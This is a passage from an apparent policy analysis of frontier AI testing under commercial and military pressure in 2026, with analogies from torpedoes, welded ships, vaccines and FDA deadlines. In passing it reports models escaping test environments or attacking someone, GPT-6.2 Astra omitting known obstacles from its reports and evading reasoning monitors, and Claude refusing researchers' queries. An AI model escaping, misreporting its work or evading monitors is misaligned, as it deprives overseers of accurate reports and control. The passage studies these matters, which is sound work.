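The point about harm holds for the pauses in training and testing that summer and in September, which came after the companies' models had escaped or attacked someone. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. But the three decisions that held up launches were based on what developers knew about their own models. Mythos Preview, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra had not caused a publicly known incident when their developers held them back. The Hugging Face breach probably made OpenAI more willing to act on its tests of the two Astra models, but its decisions still depended on those tests finding a problem.

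The pauses were short compared with the many months a company spends on a model, but long compared with the time given to testing. The 11-day pause was nearly as long as the 15 days METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the wait for a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra was longer than any testing period METR recorded with OpenAI. Whether a pause was long enough depends on what the company fixed during it. OpenAI's two-week pause was apparently too short, since another model got out of its environment in September through an error that OpenAI had not found.

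OpenAI's other launches give the sceptic a stronger argument. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. Webtekno's Turkish article *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* says OpenAI upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1 at its developer event a few weeks after Astra's launch. The 6.1 generation therefore went ahead without its largest model. This does not prove bad faith, because testing is meant to separate models that can be released from those that should be withheld, but it does mean that the cancellation set OpenAI back less than the headlines implied. OpenAI also went ahead with its long-term plans. In the newsletter that discussed its August pause, it announced that it was joining a computing project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio.

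The release of GPT-6.2 Astra gives the sceptic some support. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Poor reporting to users was one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company may have accepted in November a milder form of a problem it had rejected in September. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model could still be much more honest than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

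OpenAI was still under commercial pressure when it launched Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much weight the cancellation deserves. Suppose a reader is 75% confident that OpenAI habitually gives up real testing for speed. If a company with that habit would cancel such a launch 10% of the time, and a careful company 40% of the time, the cancellation should lower that confidence to 43%. But after a summer of breaches and lawsuits, those chances might be 30% and 50%, and the reader should still be 64% confident. In that second case, with the earlier values of *a* and *b*, 0.8 and 0.6, the forecast of wartime cuts would fall only from 0.75 to 0.73.

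Developers can therefore postpone releases in peacetime. They did so in 2026 when their own findings pointed to hacking ability, or to a model exceeding its permissions soon after similar breaches by other models had become public, and when the delay was weeks or a couple of months. OpenAI apparently kept to its launch dates for GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025. Neither model raised similar fears about hacking, and no comparable breach had yet become public. Seven decisions at two companies are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, and none involved a developer without a recent model to sell while it waited.

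## US military and government testing rules in 2026, before and during the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and its forces used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to help choose targets from the first day. The war is the closest example of how AI developers and their government treat testing in wartime, but it is a loose guide to a war over Taiwan because Iran doesn't compete with American companies to build frontier models. The US government also changed several of its AI testing rules that year, but some of the changes came before the war, so the war can't explain all of them.

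### The Pentagon's January strategy

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, sent its commanders a new AI strategy on January 9, seven weeks before the first strikes. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth put the department on a "wartime footing" and told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

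In AI research, alignment means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling his staff to accept models that sometimes behave otherwise. But he did not define the word, and officials also use it to mean agreement among offices. In that case, the sentence would be an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy. Either meaning would fit the memo, which deals with both models and paperwork.

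Hegseth's order about "blockers" is ambiguous in a similar way. He told the department to remove blockers to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He could have meant removing whatever slows testers down, or that the tests themselves were the obstacle. The same sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. So does his remedy, a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. The department's directive on autonomy in weapons is its own policy, so the board could apparently waive it. Hegseth did not tell the board to publish its waivers, which would have been the easiest way to learn what he meant.

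In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez quoted a speech in which Hegseth again listed test and evaluation, this time in a passage about barriers that the department now treated as "operational risks". Hegseth added that "we are blowing up these barriers".

Hegseth also wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and the strategy made this a primary criterion for buying models. The 30 days start after the developer has finished its own tests and released the model, so they limit how long the military can take to check and install it. The deadline does not penalize a developer for testing for another month before release, and is therefore not evidence that developers test less.

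The 30-day deadline limits the time for the military's own checks. Thirty calendar days include about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice gives for most tests, but the military must also complete security approvals and installation in that period. Its testers may also have to start without the developer's report. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after release, which would have left military testers about nine days to use it. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in the month after its release. In the same speech, Hegseth announced that Grok would join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's website for AI tools.

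Hegseth asked for monthly figures on how quickly the priority projects deployed AI, and for measures of how much staff used it and how it affected their missions. Future funding would depend mainly on usage and mission impact. A measure of mission impact could count mistakes, but he did not ask for an error rate.

His case for speed has some merit. Soldiers using a year-old model may get worse answers than civilians get from the current one, so slow approval carries safety risks too. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) criticises much of the strategy but calls the barriers "long overdue for removal". The department also had trouble speeding up. It set a July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects, but the paper reports that it missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status.

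The strategy came before the war, so it shows how officials behaved when they believed they were in a race. They had already adopted a wartime attitude to risk, so there may be fewer military checks left to relax in a larger war than a forecaster would expect.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Palantir's targeting software, Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that the command used the system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon counted 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and a book on the programme describes a later pace of 5,000 targets in a single day.

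At 1,000 targets a day, a new one appears every 86 seconds on average. If an analyst spent half an hour checking each, that would take 500 hours a day, or about 21 analysts on duty at all times. At 5,000 targets a day, it would take more than 100 analysts. Testing before deployment matters more in this kind of work than in an office, because the people using the model have less time to catch its mistakes.

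The public record contains a lot about how the government vetted Anthropic but very little about how anyone tested Claude for choosing targets. Much of that record comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Pentagon spent 18 months checking the company before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and in June 2025 the government authorised Claude for sensitive cloud computing. These checks concern whether secrets will leak, so a model could pass them all and still rank targets badly. Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the dispute over its terms of use, government customers had only praised Claude's performance. That is a supplier's account of its customers, though Lin treated it as undisputed.

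The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the military uses the model. Anthropic found its models' break-ins that summer by reading its own test records, but it had no such records from the Iran campaign. It would probably learn of any mistakes Claude made in that campaign only if the military told it.

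Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon by email that Claude's training and testing had not made it safe for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. Ranking targets for people to approve is a different task, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A model too unreliable to attack on its own may be reliable enough to rank targets, depending on its error rate and how carefully people check its rankings.

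Kane and Chaudhry warn that the checking may be poor because people tend to defer to a machine's recommendations, particularly when these are fluently written and include exact coordinates. They also cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those rates probably don't apply to targeting, because recalling a fact is a different task from sorting intelligence reports that the software supplies.

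The war is weaker evidence about developers' own testing. The campaign lasted 38 days, barely longer than the Pentagon's 30-day deadline, so a developer had little time to rush out a new model for it. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and froze changes to its training environments in April, the month the campaign ended, so at least one developer slowed down during the fighting or just after it.

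### Speed and assurance in one memorandum

On June 5 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff "without delay", and to ensure that every system they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerable means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllable means that they can monitor and correct it. Agencies therefore have to care about alignment as AI researchers use the term. In January, Hegseth had mentioned this kind of alignment only as an acceptable risk, if he mentioned it at all.

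Trump gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, both to revise their buying procedures so that they could adopt new models rapidly and to submit standard methods for testing those models. During those four months, agencies were under orders to hurry while the common test methods were still unfinished. He also asked for a plan that included a test range for national security AI, but made the range depend on funding from Congress.

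The tests he ordered cover security, reliability and whether systems work together. They don't cover whether a member of the public could get dangerous help from the same model, which is a large part of what developers test for before release. This fits better with the prediction that a state at war would add some tests and neglect others than with the prediction that it would cut testing in general.

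Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a unit from losing its software during an operation, but it could slow down repairs. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update four days after the rollout began, whereas a supplier that found a similar fault in a military model would need the government's approval before withdrawing the update.

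Critics expected speed to take priority over caution. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the passages on constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump named no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. The first objection is a little unfair, because he did name the officials who must write the test methods and a strategy for managing AI risks, though not the people who will test each model. They also attribute a one-month deadline to the memorandum, but that deadline is in Hegseth's January strategy. The published text of the memorandum, NSPM-11, has only "without delay".

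Kane and Chaudhry make a stronger point about money. On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, and they say it did not add evaluation staff or facilities to match. If each supplier released a new model every two months, testers would go from receiving one model every two months to about one a week, and under a 30-day deadline they would have about four in progress at any time. They would also have to keep retesting, because generative models change so often that the old approach of testing a system once no longer works. Hurried checks may even slow adoption, since operators who don't know how a model fails come to distrust it and stop using it.

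In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House maintains that it can meet "surging demand" while keeping systems robust and controllable. Agencies can do both if they have enough testers, so the missing budget matters more than any conflict between the memorandum's aims.

### Government access before release

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump had moved in the other direction. In Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it more widely. The arrangement applies to models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which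 models qualify, using classified tests. Trump also wrote that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The 30 days in the order come before release to "other trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together. Many summaries describe the period as a wait before public release, but the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would be within the limit.

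How long government access delays a release depends on when the access starts. Suppose a developer plans 28 days of its own tests. If the government gets the model on the first day and keeps it for 30, the release to partners moves back two days. If the government gets it only after the developer has finished, the release moves back 30 days. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, which suggests its lawyers thought a delay was likely enough to plan for.

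A May draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days for testing, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House postponed a signing ceremony on May 21 because of worries about American competitiveness, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* recounted, and cut the window to 30 days. Competition thus led the government to shorten a proposed testing period by two-thirds. The 90-day period never took effect, however, so the order still added a review.

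Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's note, called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That description leaves out CAISI, the Commerce Department body that had tested Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements, also voluntary, that gave CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The order shifted the main role to the NSA and gave the Commerce Department a consulting role, which BGR reports was missing from the May draft. CAISI's published work had been thin, but a civilian institute can publish its methods more easily than a spy agency.

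### A framework the public can't read

Agencies finished the federal framework for testing AI models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it, and that developers did not have to disclose the reviews or whether they took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. It remained unclear which models it covered, who could read it, and whether developers who took part could still share models with foreign governments.

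Even a rule that American testers go first could leave the UK's AI Security Institute very little time. If a developer had 33 days before a fixed launch date and reserved the first 30 for US agencies, British testers would get three. Months before the framework existed, the institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, so going second would worsen a shortage that developers had already created.

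The government can also put pressure on developers under a voluntary framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that, in the eight weeks after the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI gave only selected organisations access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. If so, the government could make a developer wait without a law requiring the developer to do so. The 19-day shutdown was longer than any testing window METR recorded with OpenAI, but a shutdown is not a test, and its length doesn't show what officials examined.

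De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with advanced hacking abilities, but objects that outsiders can't tell whether it does so by fixed criteria or by favour. She points out that under export rules for encryption, the government published the key lengths that triggered a review while keeping its methods secret, and she thinks it could do the same for AI.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* took a milder view, arguing that the government isn't hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet", since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking tools and defences, which it has good reason to keep private. That motive is plausible, but it makes the 30 days weaker evidence of safety testing, because an agency could spend them learning what a model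 can do for its own operations and find no fault that would delay a release.

### A developer's conditions in wartime

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The January strategy made "any lawful use" the standard language for all the department's AI contracts.

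On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats were opposites, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei refused. On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the war began the next day. The military kept using Claude in the campaign, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3.

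Anthropic therefore kept its conditions through the start of the war, and the government punished the company but did not force it to drop them. Anthropic's bargaining position may have helped, since few developers have a product that a government at war wants so badly. Lin found that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban, and that by August the government was discussing using the company's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

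The courts have since split over the designation. In April the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend it while considering the case. The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against having courts manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation violated the law it was based on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

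On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. The majority also held that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the full court to take it, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Lin's injunction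 still blocks the broader designation, so the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts but can't enforce the wider ban.

The majority's reasoning matters more for testing than the result does. The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse an order during an operation and that people would die. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court accepted as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Both are open to question. Lin described refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and found that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic never objected to particular military operations.

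Anthropic worried that Claude would act wrongly, while the Pentagon worried that it would refuse to act. Both are failures of reliability, but they need different tests, and a customer who cares mostly about refusals will pay mostly to test for them. The majority also concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. A developer can now lose military business over safety training, since that training is partly meant to make models refuse.

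Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that this would discourage safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their brief, which argues that no company can keep its promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Thayer (2026) argued the other side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. He is right that a commander can't plan around a supplier's veto. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to bar the supplier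 from other companies' defence contracts.

The dispute also bears on whether a company's peacetime habits predict its conduct under military pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after giving the UK institute three working days with an early version. In the same month it gave up Pentagon business worth up to $200 million rather than approve a use for which it thought its testing had not made Claude ready. The company's testing windows would have been a poor guide to its answer to Hegseth. One decision was about how long to test and the other about what to permit, so this single case counts against the inference but doesn't refute it.

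### Whose checks changed

| Measure, 2026 | Whose checks it affects | Effect | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon strategy, January 9 | The military's, on models already released | Waivers allowed; 30-day deadline for fielding | A classified annex |
| NSPM-11, June 5 | Military and intelligence agencies' | Faster buying; standard test methods ordered | A classified annex; some test methods |
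| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | The government's, on models before wider release | Voluntary access of up to 30 days, for hacking ability | The tests and their threshold |
| Framework, August | The same | Puts the order into practice | The framework itself |

The military relaxed checks on its own use of AI, and the government added a check on developers for the one risk that most threatened its own networks. None of these measures required developers to shorten their tests, or to test for biological weapons or for models that deceive their users. Any developer that cut those tests during the Iran war did so without being ordered to.

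Secrecy grew on both sides. A developer's system card can still list the days that METR or another outside group had with a model, but a government review leaves no public record unless the developer mentions it. As government reviews replace outside ones or push them later in the schedule, there will be fewer dated testing windows for measuring peacetime conduct. A larger war would probably speed up this change.

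## Testing under war and under deadlines in other technologies

The Iran campaign was too short to show whether AI developers would change their testing habits in a long war. Other technologies have longer records. In the Second World War the US Navy took 21 months to repair a torpedo that it had barely tested in peacetime, and American shipyards built welded ships that cracked. In 2020 the US government paid vaccine makers to overlap stages of testing that they normally run one after another. Researchers have also measured how deadlines and rivalry affect drug reviews and laboratory work in peacetime. How far this evidence applies to AI models depends on how visible failures are, whether the product stays the same after testing, whether a regulator can refuse it and whether the state pays for speed.

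### A torpedo with one successful live test

The Mark 14 was the newest submarine torpedo that the US Navy had in quantity when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Its Mark 6 exploder could set off the warhead on contact or by sensing a ship's magnetic influence as the torpedo passed under the hull, where there was no armour. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, records that a torpedo with the magnetic exploder sank an old submarine on May 8, 1926. The Navy made no other destructive test of the device before the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts two live tests that year, and in the other the torpedo passed under its target without exploding.

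The Naval Undersea Museum blames this on tight budgets and the fear of using up a small stock of torpedoes, and hurry had little to do with it. The Bureau also kept the magnetic exploder so secret that the fleet did not know about it until 1941.

The Navy's torpedo station at Newport fired plenty of torpedoes without live warheads, but its tests were flawed. Each test torpedo carried an exercise head that let it float to the surface afterwards, and this became a poorer substitute as the Bureau made the real warhead heavier. The device that controlled the torpedo's depth and the instrument that recorded it both relied on water pressure, and both sat where the pressure was misleading, so they agreed with each other while the torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep. Engineers sometimes checked the depth by firing through nets, but when the nets disagreed with the recorder, they believed the recorder.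 More firings would only have made them more confident in the wrong depth, just as repeating tests on an AI model that recognises most of them would make its testers more confident in a wrong result.

All three main faults had given some sign before the war:

| Fault | Sign before the war | When the Navy acted | Time into the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | 1938: practice torpedoes surfaced covered in mud from 90 feet of water | August 1, 1942: the Bureau told the fleet about the error | 8 months |
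| Magnetic exploder went off early | 1939: Newport reported explosions it could not explain | July 24, 1943: the Pacific Fleet ordered its submarines and destroyers to switch the feature off | 19 months |
| Contact exploder failed on direct hits | Late 1930s: Newport found too much friction on the firing pin | September 1943: the Navy corrected the fault | 21 months |

In 1938 the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance sent an officer to investigate the muddy torpedoes, but he was more struck by signs of poor maintenance. In 1939 a visiting physicist took about a week to find four causes of early explosions and reported that engineers at the Newport Torpedo Station were not using proper tests. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

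The contact fault also shows how a small update can invalidate an earlier test. Newport had strengthened the spring that drove the firing pin, and this worked until the Navy made its torpedoes faster. The harder impact then jammed the pin again, and nobody found out until the war. METR argued, in the case of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that a modest step beyond a tested model needs less testing. That is reasonable only if someone checks what the step has changed.

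Combat took the place of the missing tests, but it revealed the faults slowly. One fault could hide another, because when a torpedo passed far beneath a ship, the crew could not tell whether its exploder worked. Through a periscope, an early explosion could look like a hit. Submariners thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, whereas the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2%. A mid-1943 report from the Pearl Harbor submarine command listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 firings, a figure the official history calls untrue. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, some commanders went to sea with the magnetic exploder switched on, as ordered, then switched it off once out of sight of land. Reports from those patrols would have been worthless as evidence of how the exploder performed.

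Deliberate tests settled the arguments about the torpedoes. *Torpedoes* says the commander of the US Fleet ordered test firings with nets in the summer of 1942, while the Naval Submarine League credits Admiral Charles Lockwood, who ran his own tests at some risk to his career. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker. Its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes exploded. The captain brought one torpedo home for inspection. Lockwood's men then fired others into a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates until they found the cause.

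Zimmerman (2013) quotes the historian Clay Blair's verdict that the men in the field fixed every fault "over the stubborn opposition of the Bureau of Ordnance". The official history is less harsh, citing contradictory reports and misplaced confidence. The Bureau acted much faster on an older torpedo, the Mark 10. In January 1942, within a month of Pearl Harbor, it told the fleet that the Mark 10 ran four feet too deep. That torpedo had no magnetic exploder for the Bureau to defend, and its fault was simple to announce.

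The Navy's experience is fairly good evidence that organisations carry poor testing habits into a war. It also suggests that the people who approved a product are poorly placed to judge complaints about it. This is relevant to OpenAI, where the executives responsible for the launch date have the final say on safety. But the Navy's peacetime habits came from thrift and secrecy, and a company that tests too little because it is in a hurry might respond differently to war.

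The war eventually made the rules stricter. Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device without testing it in conditions as close as possible to battle. But wartime shortages also created new faults. Because cadmium was scarce, a new factory in Illinois used zinc to line parts of the Mark 15, a destroyer torpedo that had been fairly reliable. The zinc corroded and clogged the engines' water strainers, and the Bureau had to recall torpedoes and replate them.

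Combat would be a worse test for AI models than it was for torpedoes. A submarine crew knows within minutes that a torpedo has hit a ship without exploding, and the Navy still took 21 months to fix the problem. An analyst who approves a target that a model has ranked wrongly may never learn of the mistake. Combat also would not show whether a member of the public could use the same model to make a weapon.

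AI models also change faster than torpedoes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol seven months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so if a fault took 21 months to trace, the model in which it first appeared would probably have been replaced by then. Lessons about testing methods would still be useful, since a developer that tests one model badly is likely to use the same tests on the next.

### Repairing ships while building more

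American yards in the Second World War welded hulls instead of riveting them so that they could replace lost cargo ships quickly. The best known of these welded ships were the Liberty ships. TWI, a British welding research organisation, reports that the official inquiry of 1946 covered 4,694 welded merchant ships, of which 970, or about one in five, had fractures. Most of the fractures were survivable. According to a UNC Charlotte engineering teaching page, 127 ships, under 3%, had Class I fractures, the most serious kind. *Liberty ships and welded merchant vessel failures (WWII)*, a set of welding course notes, gives the inquiry's toll as eight ships lost or broken and 26 deaths. These figures include tankers, though popular accounts often attribute them to Liberty ships alone.

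One of those tankers, the Schenectady, split open at its dock in 1943. Its steel had passed a test suited to riveted ships, in which a crack tends to stop at a seam. In a welded hull like the Schenectady's, the plates form one continuous piece, so a crack can run through the whole ship. AI developers face a similar problem when they reuse old tests on a new kind of model, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4.5 with jailbreaks written for earlier models.

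The inquiry blamed faulty workmanship alone for only a quarter of the 2,504 fractures recorded up to August 1945, so the yards would have had a serious problem even if every welder had taken more time.

The government kept production going while it looked for the cause. After the Schenectady broke, it required crack arresters, strips or seams strong enough to stop a crack from spreading, and yards fitted them to existing ships. According to UNC Charlotte, no ship that had them failed during the war. The arresters limited how far a crack could run but left the brittle steel in place. Steel made for welding came only after the war, according to the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering failures. Two tankers, the Pendleton and the Fort Mercer, later broke apart in heavy seas with their arresters in place, killing 13 men, according to the Mariners' Museum.

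In a war, developers would probably do something closer to this than to a full stop or no testing. They would keep a flawed model in service and add monitoring or filters around it. Such repairs can be easier for AI than they were for ships, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change every copy in a day, whereas each ship had to visit a yard. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep using the old version. The June 2026 memorandum on national security AI also requires government approval for material changes to models in military use.

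AI failures are also more closely linked than ship failures, because a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model works on all of them, and users can share it within hours. The inquiry judged the number of accidents statistically small. That was a sensible way to assess thousands of separate ships, since one hull cracking in cold water did not make the next one crack. A similar count would be much less reassuring for a model, because a single discovery could make a rare failure common.

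### Running the stages in parallel

Covid-19 vaccine developers saved time in a different way. Companies normally test a vaccine in a small group, then in larger ones, and build factories once they know it works. They use each result to decide whether to pay for the next stage. Under Operation Warp Speed, a programme run by the US health and defence departments, they overlapped or combined trial phases and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished, according to GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress.

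The final vaccine trials stayed large, with about 44,000 people in Pfizer and BioNTech's and about 30,000 in Moderna's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, also wanted a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose before it would consider an emergency authorisation. GAO reported that the United States had recorded about 224,000 COVID-19 deaths by November 12, 2020, a month before the first authorisation. The FDA kept the follow-up condition despite enormous pressure to waive it. The America First Policy Institute's *Operation Warp Speed*, an admiring account, notes that authorisation still came only 11 months after researchers received the virus's genetic sequence.

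A schedule with illustrative figures shows where the time comes from:

| Stage | Length in months | Start month, in sequence | Start month, overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early safety trial | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dose-finding trial | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Large final trial | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Building the factory | 9 | 17 | 3 |
| Vaccine ready | | 26 | 15 |

The overlapped schedule saves 11 months, although the final trial lasts eight months in both schedules. However, companies risk wasting money on vaccines that fail. If the factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has a 40% chance of failing, a company that builds early should expect to waste $200 million. Few companies would take that risk alone, so the government made large payments in advance and guaranteed purchases. By January 30, 2021, five of the six vaccines in the programme had reached the final trial phase and two had authorisation. Researchers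 continued the trials of those two and kept collecting data on how well the vaccines worked.

AI developers already do some of this. OpenAI ran automated tests on GPT-4.5 throughout training, and for GPT-4o it rehearsed its tests and booked human evaluators in advance. Developers could go further by commissioning slow laboratory studies before a model is finished, or giving outside groups access at the same time as each other. In the earlier example of a 33-day window, reserving the first 30 days for American agencies left British testers with three. If both started on the first day, each would have 33 days and the launch date would not move.

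Overlapping works less well when the product is still changing. Vaccine makers sold the formula they had tested in the final trial, but a laboratory study that starts three months before an AI release would examine an unfinished version of the model, and its results might not hold for the finished one. Developers could freeze a model before its last round of tests, but they would then have to leave later improvements out of the release.

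The arrangement was safer because the FDA could withhold authorisation until the follow-up was complete, even when a company that had built a factory early had a strong incentive to launch quickly. No American agency has such clear power over AI models, and the Pentagon can reject a model only for its own use.

The torpedo and vaccine cases suggest that peacetime habits may matter more in a war than the earlier example assumed. The Navy tested badly in peacetime and was slow to improve, which fits a high value of *a*, the chance that a developer with a record of cutting tests would cut them in a war. Vaccine makers were used to strict trials and kept them in an emergency, which fits a low value of *b*, the same chance for a developer without such a record. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3 instead of 0.6, raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.75 would lift the forecast of wartime cuts from 0.55 to about 0.68,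 a larger increase than in the earlier example. But vaccine makers also had to answer to the FDA, and *b* could easily be higher for AI developers without such a regulator.

### What deadlines and rivals do to quality

Drug approvals are the closest measured parallel to a fixed launch date. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It now has six months to review a priority drug and ten for most others. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals bunched up just before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before their deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label. These estimates were rough, and the plausible range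 for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA found mistakes in the data. In July 2008 Carpenter acknowledged them but said that the agency's own records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reported that, in the new figures, 15% (about 13) of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems. With so few, errors that put two or three drugs in the wrong group could change the result a good deal.

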